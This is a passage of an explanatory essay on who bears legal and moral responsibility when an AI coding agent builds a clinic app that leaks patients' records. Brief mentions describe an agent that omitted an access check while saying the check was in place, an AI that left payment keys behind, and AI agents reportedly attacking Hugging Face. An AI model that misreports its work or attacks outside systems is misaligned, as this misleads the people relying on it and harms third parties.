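The 24 hours begin only when the manufacturer learns of the attack. A clinic that doesn't log who opens which records might never learn of an attack, so it would never miss the deadline, even though its patients would be no safer.

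### What courts and regulators have decided

A search in early December 2026 found no court judgment or regulator's decision about software that a non-programmer had built with AI. Decisions about other data leaks give some idea of what to expect. Enforcement Tracker's *Altex Romania S.R.L* describes a €10,000 fine for a company whose mobile app let users see other people's names, addresses and invoices while validating their accounts. The company had also failed to tell the people affected. According to the EDPB's *Data Protection Commission announces Final Decision* (2026), Ireland's regulator fined the national health service in August 2026 after two data breaches, under the GDPR's rules on security and on notifying regulators and patients.

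Neither case is known to involve AI-written code. But the same rules apply however an organization gets its software, so a regulator would have little reason to treat the clinic's leak differently.

Employees occasionally pay too. Enforcement Tracker's *ETid-3109* records a fine for a data breach, of which the company paid €5,400 and the responsible employee €100.

Model companies face lawsuits over harms other than flaws in customers' apps. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit is suing to hold OpenAI liable for its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case concerns what the company's own agents did, so a judgment against OpenAI would not settle who pays for a flaw in a customer's app.

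Future law could impose wider liability. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties want users as well as makers of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. Their main concern is cyberattacks, not careless app building.

A clinic that adds an AI assistant to answer patients' questions also takes on responsibility for what the assistant does. Ashurst's *Data Bytes 65* (2026) summarizes guidance from the UK's competition authority, which holds businesses responsible for whatever their consumer-facing AI agents do.

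### What platforms sell and what they accept

Building platforms advertise to people who can't code, but they generally leave legal responsibility with the customer. Questera's *GDPR & Data Privacy for AI-Built Apps* (2026), a guide for founders that promotes the building tool Greta, is unusually open about this. It lists "assuming the build platform handles compliance for you" as a common mistake and says that the platform "doesn't absorb your responsibility". The guide also says that founders who own their code can add privacy controls "directly", but a founder who can't read the code would have to ask Greta to add them and rely on its account of the result.

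A contract with a model company can leave the customer with little to recover. In its December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe, OpenAI told users to check whether the output was accurate and suitable for their purpose, and capped its liability at $100 or the past year's payments, whichever was higher. Someone paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240. Companies revise these terms often and offer businesses different ones, so the clinic has to read the version it accepts. A cap like this doesn't bind Luis, who never agreed to it, but it could limit what the clinic gets back from the model company after compensating him.

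The customer should arguably bear much of the responsibility, because a platform can't know that the clinic's appointment records contain private notes, or that parents shouldn't see them. But a platform controls its own defaults. Axios reported that some building tools made apps public unless their owners changed a setting. A platform is better placed than any of its customers to prevent that kind of leak, as well as leaks caused by a sign-in page that lets everyone in.

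The table follows the leak through everyone involved.

| Party | Likely legal position | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Acts for the clinic, and seldom pays personally | Held back real data until an outsider had tested the app |
| Clinic | Answers to the regulator and to Luis | Paid for the test, and kept private notes out of the app |
| Building platform | Has its own duties if it hosts patient data | Closed its defaults and checked that logins work |
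| Model company | Little exposure unless patient data reached it | Made the agent less likely to omit the check |
| Luis | Can claim under state law in Chicago or the GDPR in Dublin | Nothing |

The company whose model wrote the faulty code faces the least liability of the four parties that could have prevented the leak. The clinic should therefore find out in advance whether its insurance would pay. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product liability, cyber and professional cover because of the new directive. The manager could ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers an AI-written app that no engineer has reviewed.

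### Accountability inside an organization

The law mostly deals with the clinic as a whole, but somebody inside the clinic has to know that the app exists, keep it working and explain what went wrong when it fails.

In a larger organization, management may not know which apps its employees have built. *Vibe coding in the enterprise*, a guide from the privacy vendor heyData, points out that a company may then be processing personal data in systems its compliance staff have never heard of. In an opinion piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ShanShan Pa writes that an app described as "just a prototype" often launches the following week, with no time for a risk assessment. When Pa asked an AI to remove a payment feature from a test app, it removed the visible part but left the keys to the payment service behind. Pa had to ask it separately to remove the keys and then checked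 the code, which a non-programmer couldn't have done.

A register of employee-built apps can be a simple spreadsheet. For each app, it should list the purpose, the personal data it holds, the date of the last outside test, a named owner, and a second person who can take the app offline. Prototypes gradually come into use, so an app should go on the register as soon as it holds real data, even if its builder still considers it a test. The owner also needs the power and budget to get problems fixed, because otherwise the register only identifies someone to blame.

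Organizations also have to decide who approves changes. A manager who has to examine every change equally closely, however small, will fall behind or stop reading. Kang proposes three levels of oversight for regulated firms. The level depends on whether the change affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight, how directly it affects customers, whether the firm can reverse it without harming them, and what kind of data is involved.

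Kang's examples come from banking, so a clinic would have to decide which of its functions need the strictest level. It might divide changes like this:

| Oversight | What people do | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | Approve the plan before the agent writes code, then approve the release | Changing who can see a child's appointments |
| Middle | Approve the release after the agent has built and tested the change | A new layout for the appointment list |
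| Lightest | Respond if automatic monitoring finds a problem | Clearer labels in a test report |

Kang describes the lightest level as meant for changes that are low-risk in every respect, but the procedure's step-by-step rules also allow some internal changes there even if they involve personal data or can't be reversed. A staff page showing every patient's private notes could therefore go live without anyone's approval. A clinic should follow the stricter description.

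Kang also lets a type of change move to a lighter level of review after at least 20 clean releases in a row, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5 percent and compliance staff agree. A manager who approves everything unread would meet the rejection condition, with a rate of zero. Kang suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something, which could reveal unread approvals. The framework's estimate that agents would keep 84 to 97 percent of their speed comes from a calculation rather than real use.

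After a failure, the clinic needs to reconstruct what happened. A human developer can explain a decision months later, but the clinic can't question a coding agent once its session has ended. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose attaching a signed record to each code change. The record would link the change to the agent's sessions, identify the model, and name an accountable owner. It could also list the tools, the rules the agent was given, and the people who reviewed the work. A release system would reject any change without a valid record.

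Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software delivery tools. They describe a design rather than a system in operation, and they acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't prove a record is complete or true. Their format requires an owner but makes reviewers optional. A valid record could therefore name the manager as accountable for a change that no person had looked at, although an organization could add a rule against this.

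The manager can keep a simpler record where the agent can't edit it. For each release, she would note what she tried on staging, which warnings the agent gave, what she decided about them, and what she couldn't check. These notes would help the clinic if a court asked for evidence. They would also keep people from assuming that her approval covered more than it did, a risk that the architects who sign agent-drafted designs also face.

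### Whether the manager is to blame

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that people are responsible for something only if they had some control over it and some knowledge of what they were doing. The manager had authority over the app, but she didn't know that the access check was missing and couldn't have written it herself. The agent had more direct influence on the code, but blaming it would be pointless because it can't compensate Luis or answer for what it did.

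*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can be blamed despite having had only limited control. Elish takes the name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human similarly protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing situation, and much of the blame fell on them.

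The public could easily conclude that the clinic's manager left patients' records open, and might hear little about the agent's omission, the platform's defaults or the director's refusal to pay for a test. An approval button can make this worse, because it records her consent but gives her no more control over the code.

The main reply is that she chose to release the app and had complete control over that decision. The pilots had minutes to respond to an emergency, but she had weeks and could have kept real patients out of the app until someone had tested it. Her ignorance may not excuse her either. *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), by the philosopher Holly Smith, examines cases in which people unknowingly do harm because they earlier failed to find something out. If such people are to blame, the earlier failure is a large part of the reason. Even without knowing which check was missing, the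 manager could have known that she wasn't able to tell whether the app had the checks it needed. She could then have asked someone who was, as a landlord who knows nothing about wiring can hire an electrician before the tenants move in.

This reply is convincing for an owner who decides freely, like the tent-rental owner. It is less convincing for an employee whose director wanted the app by Monday and refused to pay for a test, because the director then made the important choice. The manager also has a good excuse if she asked for a secure login, confirmed that she couldn't open Luis's appointments from another patient's account, and was told by an agent that the check was in place.

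The reply also assumes she knew that an app can look normal and still leak data. After the surveys of exposed apps in 2026, someone running a clinic app could reasonably be expected to know this, but a beginner is more likely to see a platform's advertising than a security firm's report. A company that invites people who can't code to build apps for real customers should therefore warn them before they enter real data, and it deserves part of the blame if it doesn't.

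Liability also depends on the outcome more than blame does. If two clinic managers release equally untested apps and a stranger finds only one of them, both managers were equally careless, but only one clinic has patients to compensate. The EU directive justifies liability without fault as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology, and doesn't treat a manufacturer's payment as a sign of guilt.

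A clinic also has a practical reason to separate who pays from who is blamed. A manager who expects to lose her job over any leak may hesitate to report one, and in Dublin the clinic would have only 72 hours to notify the regulator.
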